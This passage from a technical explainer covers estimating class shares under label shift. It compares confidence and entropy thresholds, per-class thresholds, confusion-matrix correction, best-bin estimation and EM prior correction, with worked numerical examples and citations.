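Real models behave similarly. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied CLIP, an image model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. They ran it on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of nearly equal size. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the number that belonged there. Raising the confidence threshold made the class counts more uneven, and at 0.95 more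 than 60 of the 1,000 classes received no predictions. These results are more than four years old and come from a small version of CLIP, but they are a very direct test of the confident count because the true class shares were known and almost equal.

Wang, Wu and colleagues favour similarity between classes as the explanation. The classes that CLIP seldom predicted tended to resemble other classes, while those it predicted often were more distinct. The researchers saw the same unevenness with FixMatch, which trains a model on its own confident predictions, on ten classes of small images with four labelled examples per class. The model often misclassified ships as planes. The labelled and unlabelled data were both balanced, so the source prior cannot explain that result.

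The cause is less clear for CLIP itself. In *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also find that CLIP is more confident on some classes than on others, but they attribute this to unbalanced web training data, whereas Wang and Wu's team described the same data as roughly balanced. The cause matters because dividing out a prior could remove a bias that comes from class frequencies, but it cannot separate two classes that look alike.

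The cloud photographs help to separate the effect of the source prior from that of difficulty. Stratocumulus had 1,846 images in the full training set and altocumulus only 725, yet coverage was 32.7% for stratocumulus and 88.5% for altocumulus. The source prior would have favoured stratocumulus, so its low coverage must come from difficulty. Bou Dagher and colleagues report that the network persistently confused it with cumulonimbus. Dividing out the prior would make matters worse here by penalising stratocumulus for being common. Mixed skies, which were both rare and hard to recognise, had the lowest coverage.

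*When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) tests the two causes separately, in a method that trains image-segmentation models on their own confident predictions. Lowering the confidence threshold for poorly learned classes brought recall on the rarest classes to 77.1%. Lowering it for classes that the model predicted less often than their share of the labelled data brought recall to 76.3%, and doing both brought it to 86.4%. The two rules evidently helped different classes, so correcting only for the prior will probably leave some unevenness.

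Dividing by the model's average prediction on the target data is a risky way to estimate class shares, because that average also contains the label shift. Its advantages are that it needs no knowledge of the source and also picks up differences in difficulty. Wang, Wu and colleagues, whose goal was to train a better classifier, subtract a running average of this kind from the logits before thresholding. On the balanced ten-class images, this step alone raised the accuracy of FixMatch from 86.1% to 93.3%, and it also improved accuracy when the unlabelled data were unbalanced.

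In the balanced blood-marker model with 20% of the target ill, the average predicted probability of illness is 33.5%. Dividing by this average favours "ill" predictions because illness looks under-represented. The confident count at 0.95 rises from 21.2% to 38.2%, or to 28.9% at the half strength that Wang and Wu's team used in most of their experiments. The original model already gave the two classes equal coverage, so the adjustment removes part of the change that the user wanted to measure.

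### Probabilities that do not match the source

Dividing by p(y) assumes that the model's probabilities include the source prior as a factor exactly once, as they do under Bayes' rule. A badly calibrated model can break this assumption.

Suppose the model whose source was 20% ill is overconfident and squares the odds it should report. A patient with a marker of zero, which favours neither class, should get odds of illness of 1 to 4, but the model gives 1 to 16. Dividing by the source class shares multiplies these odds by 4, which gives 1 to 4 when the odds should now be even. If half of the target is ill, the confident count at 0.95 gives an ill share of 25.9% before the division and 37.4% after it. The division helps, but ill patients still have lower coverage than healthy ones (55% against 75%).

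*Prior2Posterior* (2024) points out that dividing by class frequencies is correct only if the model has learned p(y|x) accurately. Otherwise the model has a different *effective prior*, which the paper proposes to calculate from the model's predictions. In the overconfident example, the effective prior odds are 1 to 16, and dividing by them would make the coverages equal again.

Counting only very confident predictions does not avoid the problem. *CoVar* (2026) finds that predictions above a fixed confidence threshold of 0.95 were still overconfident on PASCAL VOC, a standard image segmentation dataset. A single calibration figure for the confident subset could also hide the differences between classes that distort the count.

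Wu and colleagues estimate an effective prior without simply averaging the target predictions. They start from a table that gives, for each true class, the average probability the model assigns to every class. They then look for class shares that would make the model's average prediction equal those same shares. For a model calibrated on its source, the source prior has this property. Label shift also leaves the averages within each class unchanged, so the table should not change with the class shares as the overall average does. However, unlabelled examples must be grouped by the model's own predictions, which include mistakes.

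Wu and colleagues use these estimates to adjust the model's scores and to replace Shannon entropy with a version that has a separate setting for each class. They apply the new entropy to choosing the most reliable of many altered copies of a single image, which is a narrower task than selecting examples for a count. A later audit, *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), points out that in Wu and colleagues' tests, the new entropy accounts for less than half of the improvement once the score adjustment is held fixed. Changing the measure of confidence therefore seems to matter less than correcting the probabilities that go into it.

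The estimate also needs enough data. The audit estimated the prior from 2,000 stored images, which is two per class on ImageNet, and class-specific entropy did worse on average than ordinary entropy. The gap grew with the number of classes. The audit attributes this to the small sample, since the original method collects examples over the whole test stream.

### Confident mistakes

The second condition, that the model makes no mistakes or that its mistakes cancel out, can also fail. Raising the threshold makes mistakes rarer on average, but not necessarily within each class.

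*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text, with networks that were standard at the time. It divided each dataset into groups that combined a class with another attribute. In a set of chest X-rays, for example, one group was patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube or other support device. Models often learn to associate the fluid with the tube that treats it, and so miss the untreated patients. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets. Accuracy in the group that started lowest improved slowly on one dataset, fluctuated on three, and fell on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour.

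They also proved that a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below. The proof assumes that the group's confidence scores, counted as negative for wrong predictions, follow a symmetric distribution such as a bell curve.

Suppose only 5% of the source patients in the blood-marker example were ill. The model then correctly classifies 31.8% of ill patients overall, which is below one half. Among the ill patients whose predictions pass a confidence threshold of 0.95, it classifies only 14.0% correctly and labels the rest healthy. If half of the target patients are ill, the confident count gives an ill share of 2.5%. Dividing out the source prior corrects this by restoring the model's recall to 84% for both classes. It would not help with the patients without chest tubes, whom the model misses for a different reason.

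These groups also affect coverage, since a class's coverage is the average over its groups, weighted by their size. If the model is confident about 80% of the patients with tubes and 20% of those without, the class has 50% coverage when the groups are equal in size. At a hospital where only a tenth of the patients have tubes, coverage is 26%. The members of the class now look different as a group, so label shift no longer holds.

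Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found both problems in *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites*. They tested a nine-species classifier on sounds recorded in conditions new to it. When they kept only the most confident 5% of clips, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 60.0%. When they kept 10%, the subset included 53% of the clips of the best-recognised species but only 3% of those of the malaria carrier *Anopheles gambiae*. If the two species were equally common in the test set, the first would outnumber the second by about 18 to 1 in the subset.

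The mistakes did not show up as low confidence either. The model misclassified all 40 *Anopheles dirus* clips with an average confidence of 0.733, among the highest for any species. These figures come from a single trained model, and the change in recording conditions probably lowered coverage and increased errors more than label shift alone would have.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining their models to minimise the loss in the worst group, which brought the groups' accuracies closer together. Stricter thresholds then improved accuracy at similar rates in every group. This training requires group labels for the source data, so a model's developer can use it, but a clinic that receives only the finished classifier cannot.

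## Choosing the entropy threshold

A stricter threshold leaves fewer predictions to count, so it adds random error even where it removes bias. The better threshold therefore depends on how many examples there are.

### Bias against sampling error

Root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of an estimate's error, combines the two. Let m be the count's value in a very large sample, b the difference between m and the true share, and n the number of predictions kept. Then

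RMSE = √(b² + m(1 − m)/n).

For the balanced blood-marker model and a batch of 512 patients from a target in which 20% are ill, a minimum confidence of 0.95 gives a much lower error than 0.70. At 0.95, about 166 patients pass. The estimated share of ill patients tends to 21.2%, so the bias is 0.012, and the sampling error is √(0.212 × 0.788/166) = 0.032. The RMSE is therefore √(0.012² + 0.032²) = 0.034. At 0.70, about 407 patients pass, so the sampling error falls to 0.022, but the bias is 0.058 and the RMSE is 0.062.

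In a batch of 64 patients, a threshold of 0.95 gives a less accurate estimate than 0.70. Only about 21 patients pass at 0.95, which raises the sampling error to 0.090 and the RMSE to 0.091. At 0.70, 51 patients pass and the RMSE is 0.085. The two thresholds have the same RMSE when the batch has about 84 patients.

| Minimum confidence | Entropy threshold | Share of patients kept | Count in a very large sample | RMSE, batch of 512 | RMSE, batch of 64 |
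|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 100% | 29.5% | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 79.5% | 25.8% | 0.062 | 0.085 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 47.9% | 22.2% | 0.035 | 0.078 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 32.5% | 21.2% | 0.034 | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 9.8% | 20.3% | 0.057 | 0.161 |

A threshold of 0.90 works almost as well as 0.95 in the large batch and is the best of the five thresholds in the small one. A threshold of 0.99 nearly eliminates the bias, but leaves almost no patients to estimate from.

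This trade-off exists only if the bias shrinks as the threshold rises. In the skewed version of the example, where illness is rarer in the source than in the target, the bias grows instead, so the user should divide out the source prior before tuning a threshold.

The user can estimate the sampling error from the target data but not the bias, which depends on the unknown class shares. On labelled source data, the user can measure how often members of each class pass each candidate threshold and which class the model assigns them. Under label shift, these rates are the same in the target data, so the user can recompute the table above for any plausible class shares.

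### A fixed entropy

FTAT's fixed threshold of 0.611 is about 88% of the maximum entropy for two classes, so "low entropy" here excludes only predictions close to 50/50.

Zhou and colleagues tested six thresholds, each the entropy of a two-class prediction [p, 1 − p] with p between 0.60 and 0.72, and concluded that FTAT is robust to slight changes in the threshold. These thresholds range from 97% down to 86% of the maximum entropy, so most people wouldn't call any of them strict. In the balanced blood-marker example, moving p across the whole range changes the hard count only from 27.6% to 25.5%, so the estimate is stable but still well above the true share of 20%.

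The test covers one dataset, DIABETE, and one small neural network, with three runs per setting. It measures how well the adapted model classifies, not how accurate the estimated class shares are. Accuracy is a poor substitute for that on DIABETE. When Zhou and colleagues removed the class-share module from FTAT, accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 60.9%, so the effect of a moderately worse threshold would be hard to detect from accuracy. F1 is more informative, as it fell by eight points, from 59.3 to 51.3.

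Their test of batch size supports the same conclusion. Accuracy barely changed between batches of 64 and 1,024, while F1 fell as the batches grew. Larger batches should give less noisy class shares, so something else must be lowering F1, perhaps the smaller number of updates the model receives.

### A fraction of the maximum

The same entropy means different things for different numbers of classes, so the threshold is commonly set at F ln K, where K is the number of classes and F is a fraction between 0 and 1. EATA, introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), uses F = 0.4. SAR, introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), uses EATA's value, and *POEM* (Yi, Deng and colleagues, 2025) still does.

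The fraction is less uniform than it looks. A prediction spread evenly over M classes has entropy ln M, so it passes whenever M is less than K^F. With F = 0.4:

| Classes | Threshold | Most uncertain even split that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.277 | None (the top class needs about 92%) |
| 10 | 0.921 | 2 classes at 50% each |
| 1,000 | 2.763 | 15 classes at 6.7% each |

With two classes the rule is much stricter than FTAT's. With 1,000 it accepts predictions that nobody would want to count as votes.

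The value 0.4 comes from a narrow experiment. Niu and colleagues tried fractions from 0.20 to 0.55 on ImageNet photographs with one kind of heavy noise, and got the best results between 0.4 and 0.5. Smaller fractions left too few examples to learn from, and larger ones included examples with harmful training signals. The researchers chose 0.4 because it needed less computation than 0.5, and used it in all their other experiments.

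Their goal was to choose examples for updating the model, and a good training set need not have representative class shares. EATA also discards predictions that resemble the average of earlier ones, which saves computation but would distort a count by removing members of common classes. Training can also tolerate many mistakes. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026) examined DeYO, a leading method that adds a second test to the entropy filter. Only about 60–70% of the examples it selected had correct predictions. On PACS, a set of images in different styles, DeYO selected 28% of the images, but only 15% of the images were both selected and correctly classified. DeYO's published gains show that a model can improve by training on such examples, but a count made from them would be close to useless.

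The same fraction also keeps very different shares of the data. On the heavily noisy images, EATA's entropy filter kept 26,694 of 50,000 (53%). With milder noise it kept 76%. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) used the same fraction, number of images, and type and severity of noise, but a network with a different normalisation method, and kept only 26%. It is therefore worth at least checking how many predictions pass the filter when reusing the 0.4 fraction.

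These models also changed as they ran. Yi and colleagues report that results are highly sensitive to the threshold, and that some examples that first fail it pass once the model has been updated. The model classified those examples correctly more often than others in the same entropy range, so entropy alone did not determine reliability. An adapted model can fail more seriously by collapsing, which means it predicts the same class for every example. SAR resets the model when its average entropy becomes very small, because a collapsed model is extremely confident. A collapsed model's predictions would pass any entropy threshold and give one class a share of 100%. Counting the unadapted model's predictions avoids both problems.

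### Entropy or top probability

With many classes, entropy and top probability can rank the same two predictions in opposite orders. Consider a classifier with 100 classes:

- Prediction A gives 0.6 to one class, 0.4 to another and nothing to the rest. Its entropy is 0.67.
- Prediction B gives 0.8 to one class and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining 99. Its entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln(0.2/99) = 0.18 + 1.24 = 1.42.

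An entropy threshold of 1 keeps A and rejects B, while a minimum top probability of 0.7 keeps B and rejects A. If the model is calibrated, A's top class is right 60% of the time and B's is right 80% of the time. The hard count uses only the top class, so B is the better prediction to include.

The disagreement can also make coverage unequal across classes. A class with one close lookalike tends to produce predictions like A, which pass the entropy filter even though the model splits its probability between the two classes. A class whose leftover probability is thinly spread produces predictions like B, which the filter removes.

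There are no direct comparisons of entropy and top probability for counting, but *Segmentation Assisted Incremental Test Time Adaptation in an Open World* (2025) compares them for the opposite purpose, choosing uncertain images for a person to label. Entropy thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 worked. At 0.6 no images qualified, and the combined score for known and new classes fell almost to zero. Top probability was less sensitive to the threshold. For a hard count with more than a handful of classes, top probability seems safer.

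### A share of the batch

We can also set the threshold separately for each batch. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) keeps every example whose entropy is no higher than the batch average, on the grounds that a fixed value needs careful design and may stop suiting the model as it changes. At least one example always passes, which prevents the division by zero that a fixed threshold can cause when no example passes. But if the model is uncertain about the whole batch, the rule still keeps the least uncertain examples.

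LEIP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses labelled validation data to choose what share of target examples to keep. If the lowest recall of any class is 84%, it keeps the 84% of target examples with the highest top probabilities. It then adds the remaining examples, so the class proportions of the first subset are only a starting point.

The argument for the rule begins with the correct premise that, under label shift, accuracy on the target cannot fall below the lowest class recall. Accuracy is an average of the class recalls, weighted by the class shares, and label shift changes the shares but not the recalls. If the lowest recall is 84%, at least 84% of the predictions are correct, whatever the new shares are.

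Zhang and colleagues then conclude that the kept set is "close to 100% accurate". This does not follow. There are enough correct predictions to fill the set, but nothing guarantees that they are the ones with the highest confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state the missing condition. If a model's overall accuracy is a and we keep a share c of its predictions, the best possible accuracy on the kept set is

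1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

Reaching this limit when c = a requires every wrong prediction to rank below every correct one.

The balanced blood-marker model has a recall of 84.1% for both classes, so LEIP's rule keeps 841 of 1,000 patients, those with a confidence of at least 0.66. The model classifies 749 of these correctly and 92 incorrectly, an accuracy of 89%. When 20% of the target patients are ill, counting the kept predictions gives an estimate of 26.6%, which is closer than classify and count's 29.5% but still well above the true share. No model of this marker could classify patients better, because the marker's values overlap between ill and healthy patients.

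With the skewed source, the rule's starting point gives a worse estimate than no filter. Recall is 62% for ill patients and 95% for healthy ones, so the rule keeps the top 62%. When half of the target is ill, this subset is again 89% accurate, but it puts the ill share at 24.7%, while classify and count, which uses no filter, puts it at 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on two sets of small images with ten classes each, where accurate models and fairly even source classes make the rule's assumption more reasonable.

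For a classifier that is very poor on some classes, they suggest using the average recall instead. Even the first part of the argument then fails, because average recall can exceed accuracy on the target. Suppose recall is 95% for one class and 25% for the other, so the average is 60%. If 80% of the target examples belong to the harder class, accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 25% = 39%. Even with perfect ranking, at most 39/60 = 65% of the kept predictions could be right.

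Keeping a fixed share of the most confident examples has a clear advantage over using a fixed threshold. Rabanser and Papernot point out that recalibration doesn't change which examples are selected if it preserves the order of the confidence scores. An overconfident two-class model that doubles every log-odds would pass far more patients at a threshold of 0.95, but its top 60% would be the same people. For the same reason, such recalibration cannot improve a bad ranking. In their tests on a set of small photographs, averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap to the ideal the most, but this is only an option for someone who can train the model.

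Keeping a fixed share of predictions also makes the threshold depend on the class shares. In the skewed example, keeping the top 62% sets the minimum confidence at 0.91 when 20% of the target is ill, but at 0.84 when half is. The coverage of ill patients rises from 27% to 43%, although ill patients themselves look the same. Any correction based on coverage must therefore use rates measured at the threshold the target batch produced, not at the same percentile of the source data. The batch-average rule has the same problem.

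### A threshold for each class

A single threshold for all classes favours those that are easy for the model to classify, such as clear sky in the photographs that Bou Dagher and colleagues used.

*Confident learning* gives each class its own threshold. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed it to find wrong labels in datasets, but its way of deciding which predictions to trust can also serve a count. It works in three steps:

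1. Run the model on labelled examples that it was not trained on.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out.

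If the average is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes, a probability of 0.7 is enough to count an example as a fox but not as a dog. When a model is overconfident about one class, that class's threshold rises with its probabilities. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under strong conditions, their procedure still identifies the label errors exactly, even if the model scales or shifts all its probabilities for a class in the same way.

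In the skewed blood-marker example, the thresholds come out at 0.59 for ill and 0.90 for healthy. They go a long way towards evening out the coverage:

| Rule | Coverage of the ill | Coverage of the healthy | Count when half are ill | Count when 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for both classes | 16.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 5.0% |
| Class averages | 63.0% | 75.8% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

They also help where dividing out the prior could not. In the example with three grades of disease, the count put moderate cases at 0%. The average confidence for those cases is 0.57, compared with 0.77 for mild and severe cases. With these thresholds, the count puts moderate cases at 37.6% when their true share is a third, and at 77.6% when it is 90%. Neither estimate is exact, but the estimate now rises when moderate disease becomes more common.

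Class averages do not equalise coverage completely, because two classes with the same average can have different numbers of examples above it. Percentiles equalise coverage more directly, an idea that Northcutt and colleagues mention but leave for future work. For the skewed model, we could set each threshold so that half of the labelled source patients in that class pass it and count as members of their own class. This gives thresholds of 0.65 for ill and 0.97 for healthy, and both classes have a coverage of 52.3%. The estimated share of ill patients is then exactly 50% when half of the target is ill, and 22.6% when 20% is, with the remaining error caused by mistaken predictions.

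These thresholds must come from labelled source data. *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment* (2024) describes Adsh, a training method that adjusts its thresholds to select a similar proportion of pseudo-labels for each class. If we used the target's own predictions to select the same proportion of each class, the hard count would not change. Suppose the model labels 300 patients ill and 700 healthy, and we keep the most confident half of each group. The subset has 150 ill and 350 healthy predictions, so the hard count is 30%, the same as classify and count would give.

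Rare classes also limit the method. With only 20 labelled examples of a class, estimates of its coverage and its average or median confidence are uncertain.

### Which rule to use

The number of available examples limits the choice of threshold. Estimating a share near 20% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 400 kept predictions, since 0.2 × 0.8/400 = 0.02². If a third of the examples pass the threshold, that means about 1,200 examples. With 1,000 classes, a batch of 512 cannot contain every class, so no threshold will make its estimated shares reliable, and the user has to pool batches first.

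The numerical settings below are starting points taken from the blood-marker example.

| Source data available | Classes | Examples to count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of every class | Any | Several hundred or more | One per class, set so that the same share of each class passes |
| Labelled examples of every class | Any | Fewer than about 100 | One per class, but looser, or pool batches |
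| Source prior only | Two | Several hundred or more | Divide out the prior, then require a confidence of 0.90–0.95 |
| Source prior only | Two | Fewer than about 100 | Divide out the prior, then require about 0.90 or slightly less |
| Source prior only | Many | Many per class | Divide out the prior, then use top probability, and check that no class has vanished |
| Neither | Any | Any | No safe default, because a stricter threshold may increase the bias |

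## Correcting the count and bringing back the uncertain examples

A user with labelled source data can correct the count when a threshold treats the classes unequally. Under label shift, each class's coverage and error rates in the source data also hold in the target, so the user can solve for the class shares that would produce the observed predictions. This calculation can also use the examples that the threshold discards.

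### Solving for the class shares

Lipton and colleagues call their version *black-box shift estimation*, because it uses only the model's outputs. Let ŷ be the predicted class. The prediction depends on the true class only through the input, and under label shift the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).

If the model labels 62% of ill patients as ill in the source, it will do the same in the target, however many ill patients there are. The share of target examples that the model assigns to class i is therefore

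q(ŷ = i) = Σ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j), where the sum runs over the true classes j.

Counting predictions on the target gives the left-hand side, and labelled source data give p(ŷ = i | y = j). Only the class shares q(y = j) are unknown, and there is one equation for each predicted class. If C is the confusion matrix with p(ŷ = i | y = j) in row i and column j, μ the list of predicted shares and π the list of true shares, then

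μ = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹μ.

With two classes this reduces to

true share = (predicted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the skewed blood-marker example, 20% of the source patients and 50% of the target patients are ill. The model labels 62.1% of ill patients and 4.5% of healthy ones as ill, so classify and count estimates that 33.3% of the target patients are ill. The correction gives (0.333 − 0.045)/(0.621 − 0.045) = 0.50, the true share.

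Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true shares as the source and target samples grow, even if the model is inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated. The proof requires that label shift holds, every target class occurs in the source, and C has an inverse. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) had already described the method as the standard procedure, and Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used it in 1966.

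The labelled examples should be ones the model did not train on. A model usually does better on its training data, so rates measured there make it look too accurate, and the correction is too small.

### Treating "not confident" as an outcome

Nothing in the derivation requires ŷ to be a class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows that the same equality holds for any fixed rule that turns an input into an outcome, even a partly random one. We can therefore let the model abstain and record three outcomes: confidently ill, confidently healthy and not confident. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the skewed model gives:

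| Outcome | Among ill patients | Among healthy patients | Observed in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently ill | 12.19% | 0.08% | 6.14% |
| Confidently healthy | 3.76% | 58.74% | 31.25% |
| Not confident | 84.04% | 41.18% | 62.61% |

Each row of the table gives an equation for the true share. Solving the first gives (6.14 − 0.08)/(12.19 − 0.08) = 0.50, and the other two also give 0.50. This calculation corrects for both coverage and mistakes because the rates in the table include both. The confident count gives 6.14/(6.14 + 31.25) = 16.4%.

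In a real batch, the rows give slightly different estimates because of sampling error. With 512 patients and exactly known source rates, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points from the first row alone, 3.7 from the second and 5.0 from the third. The best way to combine the rows is to choose the share that makes the observed counts of all three outcomes most probable, which lowers the standard error to 3.6 points.

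Correcting the ordinary predictions, with no threshold, also gives a standard error of 3.6 points. Abstaining therefore gains nothing here, because it discards the weak predictions. If we split the uncertain patients into "probably ill" and "probably healthy", which makes four outcomes, the standard error falls to 3.2 points, because the split recovers some of the information these patients carry about the class shares.

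The abstention rate helps more when a class never passes the threshold. In the example with three grades of disease, no prediction of "moderate" had an entropy below 0.611, so the confident count put moderate disease at 0%. But the model abstains on 85.6% of moderate patients and only 29.5% of mild or severe ones. If 90% of the target patients are moderate and the rest divide equally between mild and severe, the model abstains on 80.0% of them. That rate, which the confident count ignores, gives a moderate share of (80.0 − 29.5)/(85.6 − 29.5) = 90%.

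With this correction, the threshold no longer affects the bias, only the sampling error. But the rule must be the same in the source and the target. A fixed entropy threshold meets this requirement, while keeping a fixed share of each batch does not. Updating the model during use also changes the rates, as does FTAT's prior correction before thresholding. The user would have to measure the rates again for each new version of the rule.

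### When the correction magnifies noise

The two-class formula divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the skewed blood-marker example the difference is 0.575, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted share becomes an error of 1.7 points in the estimate. If the model labelled the same fraction of ill and healthy patients as ill, the difference would be zero and the predictions would contain no information about the shares.

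The readmission model in Zhou and colleagues' main test is close to this case. By the earlier calculation from its published scores, it labels about 42% of readmitted patients and 20% of the others as positive, so the correction multiplies errors by about 4.7. For a batch of 512 patients, the predicted share has a standard error of two points and the corrected share has one of almost ten, which is larger than the 7.8-point shift the correction should detect. Reducing the corrected share's standard error to two points would take about 12,000 patients, or 24 batches, even if the source rates were known perfectly.

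With more classes, the *smallest singular value* of the confusion matrix takes the place of the difference. It is close to zero when some change in the class shares would hardly alter the predictions. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that grows as the inverse square of this value. They suggest choosing the model for which the value is largest, which requires only labelled source data. The same test could help to choose an entropy threshold for the abstaining version.

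Noise can also produce impossible answers. If the skewed model labels 4% of a batch as ill, fewer than its false positive rate alone would produce, the formula gives a share of about −1%. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero. When a class is so rare in the source that the model never predicts it, they suggest averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting its top choices, merging the class with another, or using a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. After merging, the method can't estimate the merged classes separately, but it can still estimate the others well.

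*Regularized Learning under Label Shifts* (RLLS) deals with noise by pulling the estimate towards the source prior. It works with class weights w, the ratio of each class's target share to its source share, and looks for the weights that minimise

‖Aw − μ‖ + λ‖w − 1‖.

Here each entry of A is the share of all source examples with a particular combination of predicted and true class. The first term measures how badly the weights explain the target predictions. The second is a penalty that grows as the weights move away from 1, the value that means no shift. The penalty makes the estimate less noisy but biases it toward no shift. In the skewed example, the true weight for illness is 2.5. If the penalty moved all the weights halfway to 1, the illness weight would be 1.75 and the estimated share would be 35% instead of 50%.

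*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019), which introduced RLLS, reports weight errors ten times smaller than those of earlier methods when the target sample and the shift are both large. With small target samples, RLLS gets better accuracy by applying the weights only partially. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for simultaneous changes in class shares and inputs, uses RLLS as its default estimator.

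The source rates are uncertain too. Suppose the skewed model comes with 100 labelled patients, 20 of them ill. The recall for illness then has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the user measures a recall of 73% instead of the true 62%, the corrected share falls from 50% to 42%. If the user measures 51%, the corrected share rises to 62%. A larger target sample does not reduce this error.

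In *Learning Label Shift Correction for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wei, Mao and colleagues (2024) address the shortage of labels for rare classes by simulating label shifts. They draw many subsets with known class shares from the training data, record the model's average logits on each, and train a small neural network to predict the shares from those averages. Black-box shift estimation is the special case in which the network has a single linear layer. Resampling makes better use of scarce labels, but it can't supply rare-class examples that the training data lack.

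### Dividing by recall above the threshold

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, keep the idea of trusting only confident predictions but change what they divide by. They designed *best-bin estimation* for users who have labelled examples of one class only, along with an unlabelled mixture of that class and everything else. Let α be the unknown share of the class in the target, and c a minimum score for it. The share of target examples that score above c is

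t(c) = α r(c) + (1 − α) f(c),

where r(c) is the share of the class that scores above c and f(c) is the share of everything else that does. Dividing by r(c) gives

t(c) / r(c) = α + (1 − α) f(c)/r(c).

In a very large sample, this ratio is never below α, and it equals α if only members of the class score above c. The user can measure both t(c) and r(c). Best-bin estimation divides by the recall of the ill alone, while the confident count divides the number of confident "ill" predictions by the number of all confident predictions, so its result also depends on the coverage of the healthy patients.

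In the skewed example this makes a strict threshold safe:

| Minimum probability of illness | Target patients above it | Ill patients above it | Best-bin estimate | Confident count at the same confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 62.1% | 53.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.70 | 23.5% | 45.4% | 51.9% | 29.4% |
| 0.95 | 6.1% | 12.2% | 50.3% | 16.4% |

As the threshold rises, the best-bin estimate approaches the true 50%, while the confident count moves away from it.

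We can also apply the method to healthy patients. At a minimum probability of 0.95, 31.3% of target patients and 58.7% of healthy ones pass, so the estimated healthy share is 53.2%. This and the 50.3% estimate for ill patients add up to 103.5%. In a very large sample, each estimate is an upper limit, so the ill share lies between 46.8% and 50.3%. A user who applies the method to each class separately can treat the excess over 100% as a sign of how many mistakes remain among the confident predictions.

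A strict threshold still leaves few patients. In a batch of 512, the estimate at 0.95 has a standard error of 8.7 points, compared with 4.1 at 0.70. Garg and colleagues let the data choose the threshold:

1. Score a held-out set of examples of the class and the unlabelled target examples.
2. For each candidate threshold, compute the ratio t(c)/r(c).
3. Add a margin for sampling error, which grows as r(c) shrinks.
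4. Choose the threshold with the lowest total, and report its ratio without the margin.

The margin stops the procedure from picking a tiny group whose ratio is low by chance. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to α at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size if a fixed share of the class and nothing else scores above some threshold. The model only needs to rank some members of the class above nearly everything else, so it doesn't have to be calibrated. In their experiments on images and text, the models tended to do this, and the method beat earlier estimators.

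Best-bin estimation can also work when a class is missing from the source, because it needs no error rates for the other classes. If a new disease appears in the clinic, the confusion matrix has no column for it, but the estimate for pneumonia still works as long as the new disease rarely gets a high pneumonia score. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this method to estimate the share of positives in unlabelled data.

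### Using every prediction: expectation–maximisation

A user who has a calibrated model and knows the source prior does not need thresholds or confusion matrices. The method of Saerens and colleagues applies *expectation–maximisation* (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data are hidden. Here the hidden data are the target labels.

1. Start with the source prior as the estimate of the target shares.
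2. Apply prior correction to every target prediction, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target examples. This average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In symbols, with N target examples and an estimate q̂ₛ after round s,

q̂ₛ₊₁(y) = (1/N) Σ qₛ(y|x), where qₛ(y|x) is the model's prediction after prior correction with q̂ₛ.

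For the skewed model, the estimate starts at 20%. The first average is 34.7%, and later rounds give 42.9%, 46.8% and 48.6%. By the seventh round the estimate is 49.9%. In each round the average probability of illness is higher than the current estimate, so the next correction raises the probabilities further. At 50% the two are equal. The corrected probabilities are then right for the target, and their average is the true share.

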